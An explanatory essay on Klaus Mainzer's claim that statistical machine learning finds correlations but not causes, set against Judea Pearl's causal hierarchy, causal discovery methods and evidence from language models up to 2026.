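# Klaus Mainzer on the limits of statistical machine learning and the need for causal learning

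## Mainzer's argument and what he means by statistical learning

Klaus Mainzer is a German philosopher of science who has written on logic, on computability (the study of which problems a computer can solve at all) and on complex systems such as the brain. He is an emeritus professor at the Technical University of Munich, a senior professor at the University of Tübingen and a former president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts. In the foreword to Mainzer (2020), *Artificial intelligence*, he says he founded a centre for the study of technology and society in Munich in 2012 and later worked on a German roadmap for certifying AI. His argument is about machine learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Mainzer holds that such programs find regularities in data but not their causes,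 and are therefore unfit to run cars, aircraft or medical devices without further safeguards.

### The texts and their dates

Mainzer made most of the argument before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He set it out on 14 May 2019 in a Munich talk on AI and medicine, published in Rust and Mainzer (2020), *Die Zukunft der Medizin* ("The Future of Medicine"). Two sets of his English lecture slides also date from 2019: *From Proof Theory to Machine Learning*, for a summer school in Tübingen, and *From Proof Theory to Proof Assistants*. The second German edition of his book on whether machines will take over came out that year too. According to the publisher's page for the English translation, *Artificial intelligence* (2019), this was the edition that took up the safety of AI algorithms. He then published a conference paper, Mainzer (2020), *Wie sicher ist KI?* ("How Safe Is AI?"),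 and a short book with the Tübingen scholar Reinhard Kahle, Mainzer and Kahle (2022), *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI").

Two texts appeared after ChatGPT. One is a handbook chapter, Mainzer (2024), *Statistisches und kausales Lernen im Machine Learning* ("Statistical and Causal Learning in Machine Learning"), and the other is Mainzer (2025), *Grenzen der KI*, a chapter with the same title as his book with Kahle. In the 2025 chapter he added remarks on chatbots but did not change the argument. The passage explaining why nobody can trace how a large neural network works is nearly word for word the one from the 2019 talk, except that the network now has millions of elements with billions of connections instead of "thousands or even millions" of elements.

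### The argument step by step

Mainzer does not number his premises. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Today's machine learning is for the most part statistical learning: it infers general relationships from a finite sample of data.
2. Statistical correlations do not supply causes, however large the sample and however fast the computer.
3. Anyone who has to guarantee that a system is safe, or to settle who is responsible when it does harm, needs to know causes.
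4. So machine learning in safety-critical systems, meaning those whose failure can kill or injure people, needs causal learning (working out which quantities influence which) and formal proof that the software does what it should.

Mainzer himself hedges the first premise. In Munich he said that machine learning is "often" only statistics with learning algorithms, and in 2025 he wrote that current techniques "mostly" rest on statistical learning alone. His conclusion varies more from source to source. In the foreword to the English book he wrote that statistical learning "must be overcome by causal learning", which sounds like a call to replace it. In the talk, the slides and the 2025 chapter he asks only for a combination of the two. The call for a combination is the version worth testing, since nobody seriously proposes to give up pattern-finding where it works.

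Mainzer uses the example of a drug to illustrate the gap between correlation and cause. Suppose researchers find that tumours tend to shrink in patients who take a certain substance. He told the Munich audience that this doesn't guarantee a lasting medicine, because that requires knowing the laws of tumour growth and the underlying biochemistry. He calls this kind of background "domain knowledge", and he thinks AI methods succeed only in combination with it.

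The word "cause" changes meaning between Mainzer's premises. In the premise about correlations, it refers to causes in the world, such as whether a substance shrinks a tumour, while in the premise about responsibility it refers mostly to causes inside the machine, such as which of its many numbers made a car brake late. A perfect causal model of tumour growth would not explain why a network with a billion connections gave a particular diagnosis, and a program that people can read line by line may still rely only on correlations. Mainzer suggests a way to connect the two in his slides on proof assistants, which is to build a causal model of the car's own behaviour. But he tends to treat the need for causal knowledge of the world and the need to explain the machine's behaviour as one, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

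### Rules, data and hybrids

Mainzer describes statistical learning as the successor to *symbolic AI*, which uses fixed logical rules to deduce conclusions from explicit statements. Mainzer and Kahle give an example in the programming language Prolog. The program contains a list of direct flights, including Lisbon to Frankfurt and Frankfurt to Stuttgart, and two rules: a city is reachable if a direct flight goes there, or if a direct flight goes to another city from which it is reachable. When a user asks whether Stuttgart is reachable from Lisbon, the program derives the answer "yes", which nobody had entered, through steps that anyone can follow.

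Expert systems applied the same idea to the knowledge of doctors and engineers. Their builders questioned a specialist, turned the answers into rules, and added one part that drew conclusions and another that explained them to the user. The approach ran into trouble because much of what people know, such as the grammar of a language, is too intricate to write down as rules, and with many rules the computing time can become intolerable. Some skills also never take the form of rules. Mainzer and Kahle remark that a learner driver can get the first lessons from a textbook, but after that only practice helps.

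*Subsymbolic AI* starts from the practice. It takes in examples and generalises from them, so induction replaces deduction and statistics replaces logic. Mainzer and Kahle use *hybrid AI* for systems that combine learning algorithms with logical and knowledge-based methods, and they place it above both of the others on a scale of degrees of intelligence. The remedy in Mainzer's argument belongs here, since it joins learning to proof. (In the 2025 chapter he also uses "hybrid" for hardware that mixes digital, analogue and quantum computing, which is a different idea.)

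In the preface to the 2022 book, Mainzer and Kahle conclude that flat statements about the limits of AI hold only for particular fields, systems and stages of development. This warning applies to Mainzer's own claims as much as to anyone's. Their example is the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published a bestseller in 1972 on what computers cannot do. The limits he described turned out to be those of symbolic AI only, and neural networks later did many of the things he had ruled out.

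### The formal definition

Mainzer takes his definition of statistical learning from the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik and spells it out most fully in the Tübingen slides. The learner receives *n* pairs of data,

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ),

where each x is an input and each y the output that went with it. In medicine x might be a patient's measurements and y the response to a drug. The definition assumes that the same unknown random process generated every pair, and generated each one independently of the rest. A joint probability distribution P(X,Y) describes that process: it fixes how probable every combination of input and output is. To learn, in this sense, is to estimate some property of P(X,Y) from the pairs. Mainzer lists three such properties:

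- The expected output for a given input, f(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Statisticians call this regression. An example is the average fall in blood pressure among patients with measurements x.
- The more probable of two classes, f(x) = argmax P(Y = y | X = x), where y is either +1 or −1. This is classification, such as sorting tissue samples into cancerous and healthy.
- The density p(x, y) of the distribution itself, assuming it has one. Whoever knew the density could calculate the other two.

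Mainzer acknowledges that statistical learning has had successes. One he cites comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where physicists in 2018 used machine learning to pick out a particular decay of the Higgs boson from billions of proton collisions. He explains the general method in his slides. For the measurements x from one collision, the best possible test uses the ratio f(x | signal) / f(x | background), which is high where x is much more typical of the wanted event than of everything else. Nobody knows the two probability densities, so physicists simulate collisions of both kinds and train an algorithm to approximate the ratio. Mainzer concluded in Munich that theory had to come first, because the algorithm searched for a pattern that physicists had already predicted.

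### How a network learns

The usual tool for such estimates is a neural network, a loose imitation of the brain made of simple units in layers. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and each connection has a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. Mainzer's slides use a simple function that changes sums below 0 to 0 and sums above 1 to 1, and leaves anything in between unchanged. In a network that recognises faces, the first layer distinguishes coloured pixels, the second joins them into corners and edges, the third assembles parts of faces, and the fourth assembles whole faces.

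Training means finding good weights. In supervised learning, the desired output for each example is known, so one can measure the network's error. Backpropagation traces this error back through the layers and corrects each weight according to how much it contributed.

A network with one input, one intermediate unit and one output can show how training adjusts weights (the numbers are invented). The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, so the intermediate signal is 0.5 and the output is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the desired output is 1, the error is 0.8. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by 0.5 times the increase, because that weight multiplies a signal of 0.5. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by 0.4 times the increase, because its effect passes through the second weight. The algorithm changes each weight by the error times the weight's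 influence on the output times a step size, here 0.5. The second weight rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, to 0.6, and the first by 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, to 0.66. The output is now 0.66 × 0.6, or about 0.40, twice what it was. Training a large network repeats these steps for billions of weights and many examples.

If the training minimises the squared error over many pairs, the network's function approaches the regression function E[Y | X = x] from the list above. The network is a very flexible way of estimating a property of P(X,Y), and nothing in the procedure depends on why an output goes with an input. This is why Mainzer can say that the regularities the network finds depend only on the probability distribution of the data.

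### What a fixed distribution leaves out

The case against purely statistical learning is largely an objection to its assumption that one distribution generates all the data. Mainzer's tumour example, with numbers that are again invented, shows why this assumption matters. A hospital has 100 younger and 100 older cancer patients. Tumours shrink in 60% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones, and the substance has no effect on either group. But the doctors have given it to 80 of the younger patients and only 20 of the older. Tumours shrank in 48 + 4 = 52 of the 100 patients who took it and in 12 + 16 = 28 of the 100 who did not.

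A statistical learner will correctly estimate 52% against 28%. For the next patient who arrives at this hospital, under these doctors, the expected chance of recovery is higher if they have taken the substance, because taking it is a sign of youth. If the hospital then gives the substance to everybody, tumours shrink in 80 patients out of 200, or 40%, exactly as before. The estimate was correct for the old P(X,Y), but the hospital's decision changed how X comes about and so produced a new distribution, for which the old data give no guarantee. Data from more patients of the same kind would only have made the 52% more precise.

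The same thing can happen to a machine that acts on its own predictions. In Munich, Mainzer described a toy car that senses nearby objects and collisions and learns to associate the two. Suppose the car then starts to brake whenever an object is nearby. Nearby objects no longer lead to collisions, and a learner that used only the new data would learn to treat them as harmless. To avoid this mistake, it has to represent braking as something that changes the outcome.

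Mainzer reproduces a diagram of this difference from a 2017 textbook by Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf. In it, a probabilistic model covers observations, while a causal model also covers changes and interventions. An intervention sets a quantity from outside, as an experimenter does. This part of the argument is not unusual. Schölkopf (2022), in *From statistical to causal learning*, describes the same path from symbolic AI through statistical learning to models of interventions. *Learning causal mechanisms* (2019) adds a practical reason to take this path, since causal models are more robust to the changes that occur in real datasets.

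Mainzer's definition of statistical learning does not cover all of machine learning. He himself describes reinforcement learning, in which a robot looks for a route to a goal and regularly receives feedback on its progress. The robot's moves determine what data it gets next, so it intervenes all the time. It may or may not learn about causes this way, but its data do not come independently from one fixed P(X,Y). To that extent, the premise that machine learning is statistical learning is too broad, even with the qualifier "mostly".

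### Weak and strong AI

Mainzer ranks statistical learning below causal learning and calls it "weak AI". He said in 2019 that any simple organism can learn this way without formulas, and that even a worm will shrink back from a dangerous situation after meeting it often enough. He contrasts this with Newton, who looked for the law behind falling apples instead of collecting correlations among them, and who derived from the law of gravitation a model of the planets that made exact predictions. An algorithm that could find causal models would, in Mainzer's view, be a first step towards "strong AI". He made the same distinction in the 2024 handbook chapter.

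Mainzer uses "weak AI" and "strong AI" differently from the philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms in 1980 in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. For Searle, weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. He rejected strong AI and held that no program could produce understanding just by manipulating symbols, however well it performed. Mainzer's distinction concerns only performance. In the English book he calls a system intelligent if it solves problems independently and efficiently, and in the Munich talk he added that machine intelligence does not require consciousness or feelings. He would therefore count a program that discovered causal laws as a step toward strong AI, though Searle could still deny that it understood them.

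The comparison with a worm fits badly with that definition of intelligence, in which intelligence is a matter of degree and depends on the complexity of the problem. By this measure, a system that sorts billions of particle collisions is far more intelligent than a worm, even if both learn by association. The comparison identifies a shared method but is little evidence of how far that method can go.

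Still, a distinction about performance can be tested. In 2019 Mainzer said that software would pass if it could find a causal explanation by itself, for example in a biochemical dataset, and use it to give reasons for a medical diagnosis. He expected this to take much more research.

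## Causal learning and the appeal to Judea Pearl

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a mathematical version of Mainzer's second premise, that correlations do not establish causes however large the sample. Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes seeing something happen from making it happen. His version is more exact than Mainzer's, and it implies that people can often infer causes from correlations with much less knowledge than Mainzer thinks they need.

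### Three levels of questions

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

- Association, written P(y|x): how probable is y among the cases where x occurred? A shop can learn from its receipts that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- Intervention, written P(y|do(x)): how probable is y if somebody sets x from outside? An example is what will happen to sales if the shop doubles a price. Old receipts do not settle this, because past prices may have risen for reasons that also changed what customers wanted.
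- Counterfactuals, written P(yₓ|x′,y′): given that x′ and y′ actually occurred, how probable is it that y would have occurred under x instead? "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a question of this kind.

Schölkopf's 2022 paper illustrates the difference between interventions and counterfactuals with a small numerical example. Suppose Y is three times X plus random noise that averages zero. If somebody sets X to 1, Y will be 3 on average. Take a single case in which X was 2 and Y was 6.5. The noise in that case must have been 0.5, so if X had been 1, Y would have been 3.5. The counterfactual answer uses what happened to work out the hidden circumstances of the case, here the noise. This requires the equation itself, because knowing only that X influences Y is not enough to calculate the noise.

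Pearl's main claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Observations, however many, do not determine P(y|do(x)). Experiments do not in general determine counterfactuals either, since researchers cannot rerun a trial on the same patients without the drug. Pearl applied this to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, arguing that a system that only optimises some property of the observed data remains at the level of association, however sophisticated that property is.

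The claim that "data alone cannot supply causes" is true only if "data" means passive observations. The results of a randomised experiment are also data, and they yield P(y|do(x)) directly.

### What Mainzer takes from Pearl

Mainzer takes little from Pearl directly. He cites Pearl in one footnote of the 2025 chapter, attached to the sentence that says we must find the causes and effects behind the measurements, and does not name him in the Munich talk or the slides on proof assistants. Mainzer clearly cares about "causality versus statistics", since he and Kahle gave it its own section in their 2022 book and he made it the subject of the 2024 handbook chapter. But the formal scheme in the slides is by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, and Pearl's influence comes through them. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf writes that Pearl, among others, shaped his understanding of causality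 and that much of this understanding went into his textbook with Peters and Janzing.

The scheme, as it appears in Mainzer's slides, has four parts:

| | From model to data | From data to model |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model | statistical reasoning | statistical learning |
| Causal model | causal reasoning | causal learning |

Mainzer's 2025 definitions follow the lower row. Causal reasoning starts from a causal model, by which he means assumed laws of cause and effect, and derives what the data should look like, including after an intervention. Causal learning goes the other way and tries to find the causal model from observations, measurements and interventions. He adds that this always requires further assumptions about the laws and structure of the field.

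The definitions stop at Pearl's level of intervention, which is awkward for Mainzer's argument because he wants causal knowledge partly to settle who is responsible for an accident. Pearl points out that a civil court asks whether the injury would probably not have happened *but for* what the defendant did. This question is counterfactual, and a model that covers only interventions may not be enough to answer it.

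Mainzer and Pearl rank kinds of intelligence similarly. Pearl compares machine learning to natural selection, which gave eagles and snakes superb eyesight over millions of years. Humans, by contrast, took barely a thousand years to build eyeglasses and telescopes because they could imagine what would happen if they changed something. Like Mainzer, Pearl concludes that purely statistical systems cannot be the basis of "strong AI". Mainzer uses that term roughly as Pearl does, though this use is odd compared with Searle's.

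### The drug and the tumour

Mainzer gives no figures for his example of a substance that seems to shrink tumours. Here are some invented ones, for 200 patients:

| Stage of tumour | Took the drug | Of these, improved | Did not take it | Of these, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Late | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All patients | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

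Overall, patients who took the drug did more than twice as well, but within each stage the drug made no difference. Whether the drug works depends on how the stage and the drug are related, which the table does not show.

Suppose first that the patients already had an early or a late tumour when they arrived, and that the doctors gave the drug mostly to the early cases. The stage is then a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and improvement, as age was in the earlier hospital example. To predict what happens if the hospital treats everybody, Pearl deletes the arrow from stage to drug, since the stage no longer decides who gets it. Without that arrow, the right weights are the shares of early and late tumours among all patients, and not their shares among those who took the drug. With z for the stage, the two quantities are

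P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z),

where the sum runs over both stages. For patients on the drug, the upper formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The lower one gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%, and it gives 50% without the drug as well. The drug does nothing.

Suppose instead that all the patients started out alike, and that the doctors recorded the stage some months after treatment began. The drug kept 80% of tumours at the early stage, and only 20% stayed there without it. The stage is then a *mediator*, a variable through which the drug acts. Adjusting for it would remove the effect the doctors want to measure. If nothing else influenced who took the drug, P(y|do(x)) equals P(y|x), and the whole gap of 36 percentage points is the drug's effect.

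Every number in the table is the same in both stories, and data from a million more patients would not help us choose between them. Mainzer is right about this, and the problem also occurs in real data. Schölkopf discusses a study of kidney stone treatments in which stone size was a confounder, so researchers had to adjust for it. He contrasts it with figures from early 2020 on the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death. Italy had a lower share than China in every age group but a higher share overall, because more of its cases were in old people. Age is plausibly a mediator between country and death here, so an estimate of the total effect of country should not adjust for age.

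Mainzer is less convincing when he says that what is missing is the laws of tumour growth and the underlying biochemistry. We can choose between the two stories above if we know whether the doctors recorded the stage before or after the first dose, because later events do not influence earlier ones. And if the hospital decides by coin toss who gets the drug, it can measure the effect without any theory of tumours. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

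Mainzer could reply that in Rust and Mainzer he spoke of a guarantee for a *lasting* medicine. A trial shows what a drug did for the patients in it over the months that it ran. It doesn't settle whether the drug will work in other patients or after the tumour has adapted, and knowing the mechanism helps a great deal in judging that. Pearl similarly argues that when a machine moves to a new environment, one has to know which mechanisms have changed to correct for the move. But this supports only the narrower claim that the laws are useful for extending a result to new conditions, whereas Mainzer claims that they are necessary for obtaining it.

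### Causal graphs and domain laws

In general, Pearl needs a *causal graph*, whereas Mainzer asks for the laws of a field. A causal graph consists of the relevant quantities and arrows that show which ones directly influence which others. It does not specify how strong an influence is or what equation it follows, because the data can supply that. The missing arrows are the substantive assumptions. If there is no arrow from the drug to the stage, for instance, the person who drew the graph assumes the drug does not affect the stage.

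Pearl describes a procedure that takes a question, a graph and a dataset. It first uses the graph to derive a formula for the answer, such as the lower of the two above, or reports that no formula exists. If there is a formula, it then estimates the answer from the data, possibly with a neural network. Pearl acknowledges that the estimate is only as good as the assumptions in the graph. In his own example, a third variable influences both treatment and outcome, and the treatment may influence the outcome, so an arrow connects every pair of variables. Such a graph has no consequences that can be checked against the data.

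The causal graph needs a source, and domain knowledge is an obvious one. This is the strongest argument for Mainzer's position. LMU Munich reported on a 2024 study of causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes, in which the machine makes estimates using causal knowledge that people supply. Stefan Feuerriegel, who heads the team, said that "we give the machine rules for recognizing the causal structure".

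But knowledge of this sort is usually much cruder than a law. Schölkopf places causal models between differential equations and purely statistical models. Differential equations, such as those of physics, can answer almost any question about a system but are hard to learn from data. Purely statistical models are easy to learn but fail as soon as somebody intervenes. He also remarks that for medical data there is usually no model of the mechanism. If Mainzer's standard were the laws of cell growth, most of medicine, including the parts that work, would fail to meet it.

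### Hume and Kant

Mainzer traces the dispute to the eighteenth century. In his telling, the Scottish philosopher David Hume held that all knowledge rests on sense impressions, which the mind associates by habit when they often occur together. After enough storms, for example, people expect thunder when they see lightning. On this view there are no causal laws beyond the association. Immanuel Kant held that reason can put forward causal laws as hypotheses and test them by experiment, because causality is a *category*, one of the basic concepts that the mind brings to experience rather than derives from it. Kant thought that physics had worked this way since Galileo and had become a science only by doing so.

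Hume stands for statistical learning and Kant for causal learning. Mainzer sums up his view by writing that statistical learning "without causal domain knowledge is blind", which echoes Kant's remark that intuitions without concepts are blind.

This history is rather unfair to Hume. He also described a cause as something without which the effect would not have existed, and Pearl therefore names him as an ancestor of counterfactuals, which are at the top of the hierarchy rather than the bottom. Mainzer's thunder example is good, though, perhaps better than he intended. An electrical discharge causes both the flash and the thunder, so someone who relied on association alone might wrongly expect to prevent the thunder by hiding the flash.

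The larger difficulty is that Kant does not help us choose between causal explanations. The category of causality entitles us to look for a cause of the patients' improvement, but it does not tell us whether the stage of the tumour influenced the treatment or the treatment influenced the stage, since both explanations are causal. Kant left particular laws to experience. To decide, we need an experiment or some fact about the order of events, and a follower of Hume can use those as well.

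### Newton and the Higgs particle

Mainzer's favourite example of causal knowledge is Newton's law of gravitation. In the 2025 chapter, he treats the model of the planets as causal because it satisfies the laws of Newton's theory, just as a model of a tumour should satisfy the laws of cell biology.

Bertrand Russell would have objected, because he argued in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913) that causes do not appear in advanced physics at all. His main example was gravitation. The Earth and the apple pull on each other, and the law of gravitation is a formula that connects their positions and motions at different times. One can use it to calculate tomorrow's positions from today's or today's from tomorrow's, and nothing in it marks one state as the cause and the other as the effect.

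Schölkopf's paper contains one reply. If a differential equation describes how a system changes, then the system's state a moment from now is its present state plus a small change that depends on the present state. The equation therefore shows which quantities influence the next value of which others. As Schölkopf says, this works only if the equation describes the real mechanism. The reply also assumes that influence runs forward in time, and Russell could point out that the same equation lets one calculate earlier states from later ones.

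I think most defenders of Pearl would say that a better reply is to ask what an intervention would do. If a space probe fires its engine, we can use Newton's law to calculate where it will go, which differs from where it would have gone otherwise. "Cause" only has to mean that the intervention makes this difference. Admittedly, nobody can carry out the intervention on planets, and several critics doubt that do(x) makes sense for quantities that no experimenter can set. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl answers that do(x) stands for a minimal change that sets one quantity and leaves all other relationships alone, and that researchers may apply it whether or not anyone could make the change. If he is right, Newton's theory does contain causal knowledge, but this is because it can be used to answer questions about interventions, and not because the law itself distinguishes causes from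 effects, as Mainzer's phrase "causal law" suggests.

In Munich, Mainzer gave the Higgs particle as an example, saying that CERN had reported its definitive discovery in August 2018 and that machine learning, not a human physicist, had made it. This overstates the role of machine learning. Physicists at CERN announced the discovery in July 2012, and in 2018 they reported that they had observed the particle decaying into bottom quarks. Mainzer's point that theory had to come first still holds.

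In terms of the four-part scheme, physicists reasoned from a causal model to the expected data, and a statistical learner then searched for the pattern. No machine learned a causal model. The example is good evidence for combining pattern-finding with theory. It is also evidence that ordinary statistical learning can do very well once people supply the theory, so it does not particularly support the call for causal learning.

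### Finding causes in data

Mainzer asked in Munich whether there are algorithms that find causal models "under suitable conditions", and mentioned that he was involved in research on this. Such algorithms exist. Researchers call the task *causal discovery*, and it is the part of the field that most directly tests his premise.

The invented table above shows how they work. A common method, the PC algorithm, starts by linking every quantity to every other and then removes links that the data do not require. Drug and improvement go together overall but are independent among patients at the same stage, so the algorithm removes the link between them and keeps drug–stage–improvement. If the method's assumptions hold, any effect of the drug on improvement must go through the stage. The algorithm cannot determine which way the arrow between drug and stage points, because the independences are the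 same whether stage is a confounder or a mediator.

The algorithm can still infer the direction of some arrows from the data. Rain and a sprinkler can both make a lawn wet. The two may be unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and it has not rained, somebody probably turned the sprinkler on. Independent causes become dependent once one knows their common effect. Only this arrangement of arrows produces that pattern, so the algorithm can work out that both arrows point to the lawn.

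Schölkopf's 2022 survey sets out the assumptions behind such inferences:

- There are no cycles, so no quantity influences itself by way of others.
- There are no hidden confounders. Every common cause of two quantities in the data is itself in the data.
- Once one knows the direct causes of a quantity, it is independent of everything that it does not itself influence. This is the *causal Markov condition*, and it follows from the two assumptions above in the usual kind of model.
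- Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from coincidence. This is *faithfulness*. It fails if, say, a drug shrinks tumours but is toxic enough to do exactly as much harm, because the data then show no connection between the drug and survival.

Further assumptions can help distinguish cause from effect. If the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, a model of the same form usually does not fit in the reverse direction, which reveals which quantity is the cause. This doesn't work when the function is a straight line and the quantities follow a bell curve, which is a common case. Other methods compare data from several environments. The distribution of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but temperature depends on altitude in much the same way in both countries, as one would expect if altitude influences temperature.

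These assumptions matter for Mainzer's argument because hardly any of them is a law of physics or biochemistry. They are general enough for a program to apply them to tumours, prices or the weather. Calling statistics without domain knowledge "blind" is therefore an overstatement, since correlations combined with general assumptions rule out many causal models, though several often remain. Mainzer's definition of causal learning is more careful than his slogan because it includes "structural assumptions" as well as laws.

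The methods have several limitations in practice. Hidden confounders are common in medicine. One algorithm, FCI, allows for them, but it leaves the direction of some arrows in the graph undetermined. Tests for independence are unreliable when the data are limited and many quantities are involved. The number of possible graphs also grows very quickly, from 29,281 for five quantities to more than four quintillion for ten. For telling cause from effect in a single pair of quantities, the 2022 survey reports a range of methods that do "better than chance". That is progress on a problem people once considered unsolvable, but it is not enough to base a prescription on.

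This also bears on Mainzer's test for strong AI, in which software has to find a causal explanation in a biochemical dataset by itself. Schölkopf describes two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait. Switching off one gene reduces the trait because that gene is a cause, while switching off the other has no effect because it only shares a cause with the trait. If the dataset contains only the two correlations, no program or scientist, however able, can tell the genes apart. If it also includes the experiments that switched the genes off, a fairly simple program can. Pearl's barrier is a lack of information that limits people and machines alike, so a machine's failure on such a dataset is little evidence about its intelligence unless we know what the data contained.

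## Whether today's AI models fit his description

Mainzer thought chatbots confirmed what he had been saying since 2019. In the 2025 chapter he calls ChatGPT nothing more than a "stochastic machine" that recombines text, images and speech by recognising patterns. He probably formed this view early, since the volume grew out of a Munich conference on 29–31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, as Rathgeber, Maier and Lesch explain in *Vorwort* ("Foreword"). In Mainzer (2024), *Chatbots und Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Chatbots and Artificial Intelligence"), he grants that the technology has enormous potential but accuses many supposed experts of deliberately exaggerating to feed the hype and their business.

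### What he says ChatGPT cannot do

The 2025 chapter contains four claims about ability:

- ChatGPT cannot do even the simplest mathematics. It knows numbers only as far as it can extract them from its training texts.
- It may reproduce the definition of a prime number, but it cannot decide whether a given number is prime.
- It cannot write computer programs. It imitates and recombines stored fragments by guessing, though so well that educated people cannot tell the difference.
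- Logical and causal thinking are foreign to it.

Mainzer supports this with a single footnote to his 2022 book with Kahle, which came out before ChatGPT. He is therefore arguing from how such systems learn, not from tests of what they do, though tests were available. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), researchers gave 709 mathematical prompts to the January 2023 versions of ChatGPT and graded the answers by hand, then gave 170 of the prompts to its successor, GPT-4. They judged both models well below a graduate student, but found that ChatGPT was useful for looking up mathematical facts and that GPT-4 could handle a good deal of undergraduate mathematics. Mainzer was right that early chatbots were bad at mathematics, but "cannot do the simplest" was already too strong.

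### Training and ability

Mainzer's account of the mechanism is better. Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If x is the text so far and y is the next token, the network estimates P(Y = y | X = x). This is the classification task from his definition of statistical learning, with many thousands of classes instead of two.

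The limits on ability do not follow from this. Suppose the text so far is "137 × 249 =". The best prediction is 34113, and a network might have memorised it. But there are about 80 billion billion ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any collection of text contains, so a network that reliably predicts their products must have some way of calculating them. Training rewards correct predictions, whatever procedure the network uses to make them. Whether training finds a good procedure has to be tested, and in early 2023 it mostly had not found one for long multiplication. A current model can also write out intermediate steps, or determine whether a number is prime by writing and running a short program that tries all possible divisors.

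Mainzer partly concedes the general point. He says that much of journalism and the humanities also consists of recombining familiar patterns, and that chatbots simulate a large part of human background knowledge and intuition. If recombination can achieve that much, describing what a system does as recombination doesn't establish the system's limits.

### Mathematics, programs and diagnoses in 2026

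On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Mainzer chose primes to illustrate what chatbots cannot do, so the proof is an awkward counterexample for him. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published 17 million lines in the language of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a formal proof.

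The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists their checks. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, not just one that looks similar. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes another check, in which one program went through all 1,484,729 definitions and statements the results depend on and found no errors.

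It is hard to say how much of this Claude could have done alone. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he found the proof "working with Claude". Claude's contribution is clearer in a result from a month earlier on the logic problem 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be satisfied by some choice of true and false for the letters. With n letters there are 2ⁿ choices, and many computer scientists assumed that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes this, and an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. Mainzer and Kahle list solving such problems among the main achievements of the older, logic-based AI, but here a system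 that learned from data found a better method than the logicians had.

Mainzer's claim about programming has held up no better. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Riemann proof is also a very large piece of code, and all 175,187 of its files compile. Mainzer might still call this guessing, because a model typically proposes something and tries again if the compiler or a test rejects it. But Lean only checks whether a step is valid, and most valid steps lead nowhere. The model also has to choose promising steps, as mathematicians do, whether or not that counts as guessing.

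Medical diagnosis is closer to Mainzer's own examples, but the evidence from it is weaker. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. But a diagnosis can rest entirely on association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. Mathematics has a similar drawback as evidence, since nobody intervenes on mathematical objects. These results refute what Mainzer says about mathematics, programming and logical thinking, but they do little to confirm or refute his claim about causal thinking.

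### Tests on causal questions

Language models seemed to do very well on the first large tests of causal reasoning. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models about a hundred pairs of quantities from a standard collection, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which quantity in each pair influences the other. GPT-4 got 97% right, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. However, the earlier methods worked from measurements of the quantities, while GPT-4 saw only their names. Kıcıman and colleagues also found signs that GPT-4 had memorised part of the collection.

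Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) drew the sceptical conclusion in *Causal Parrots*. Text contains many statements of causal facts, for instance that it gets colder as one climbs. A model that learns which words go together will learn that "altitude", "causes" and "temperature" do, and can then answer the question without ever having related an altitude to a temperature. In their view a language model picks up correlations between causal *statements* and repeats them, and it fails where no text contains the answer. This is the best version of Mainzer's position, because it explains the successes as well as the failures. (One of its authors, Kristian Kersting, had discussed examples with Kahle for the 2022 book.)

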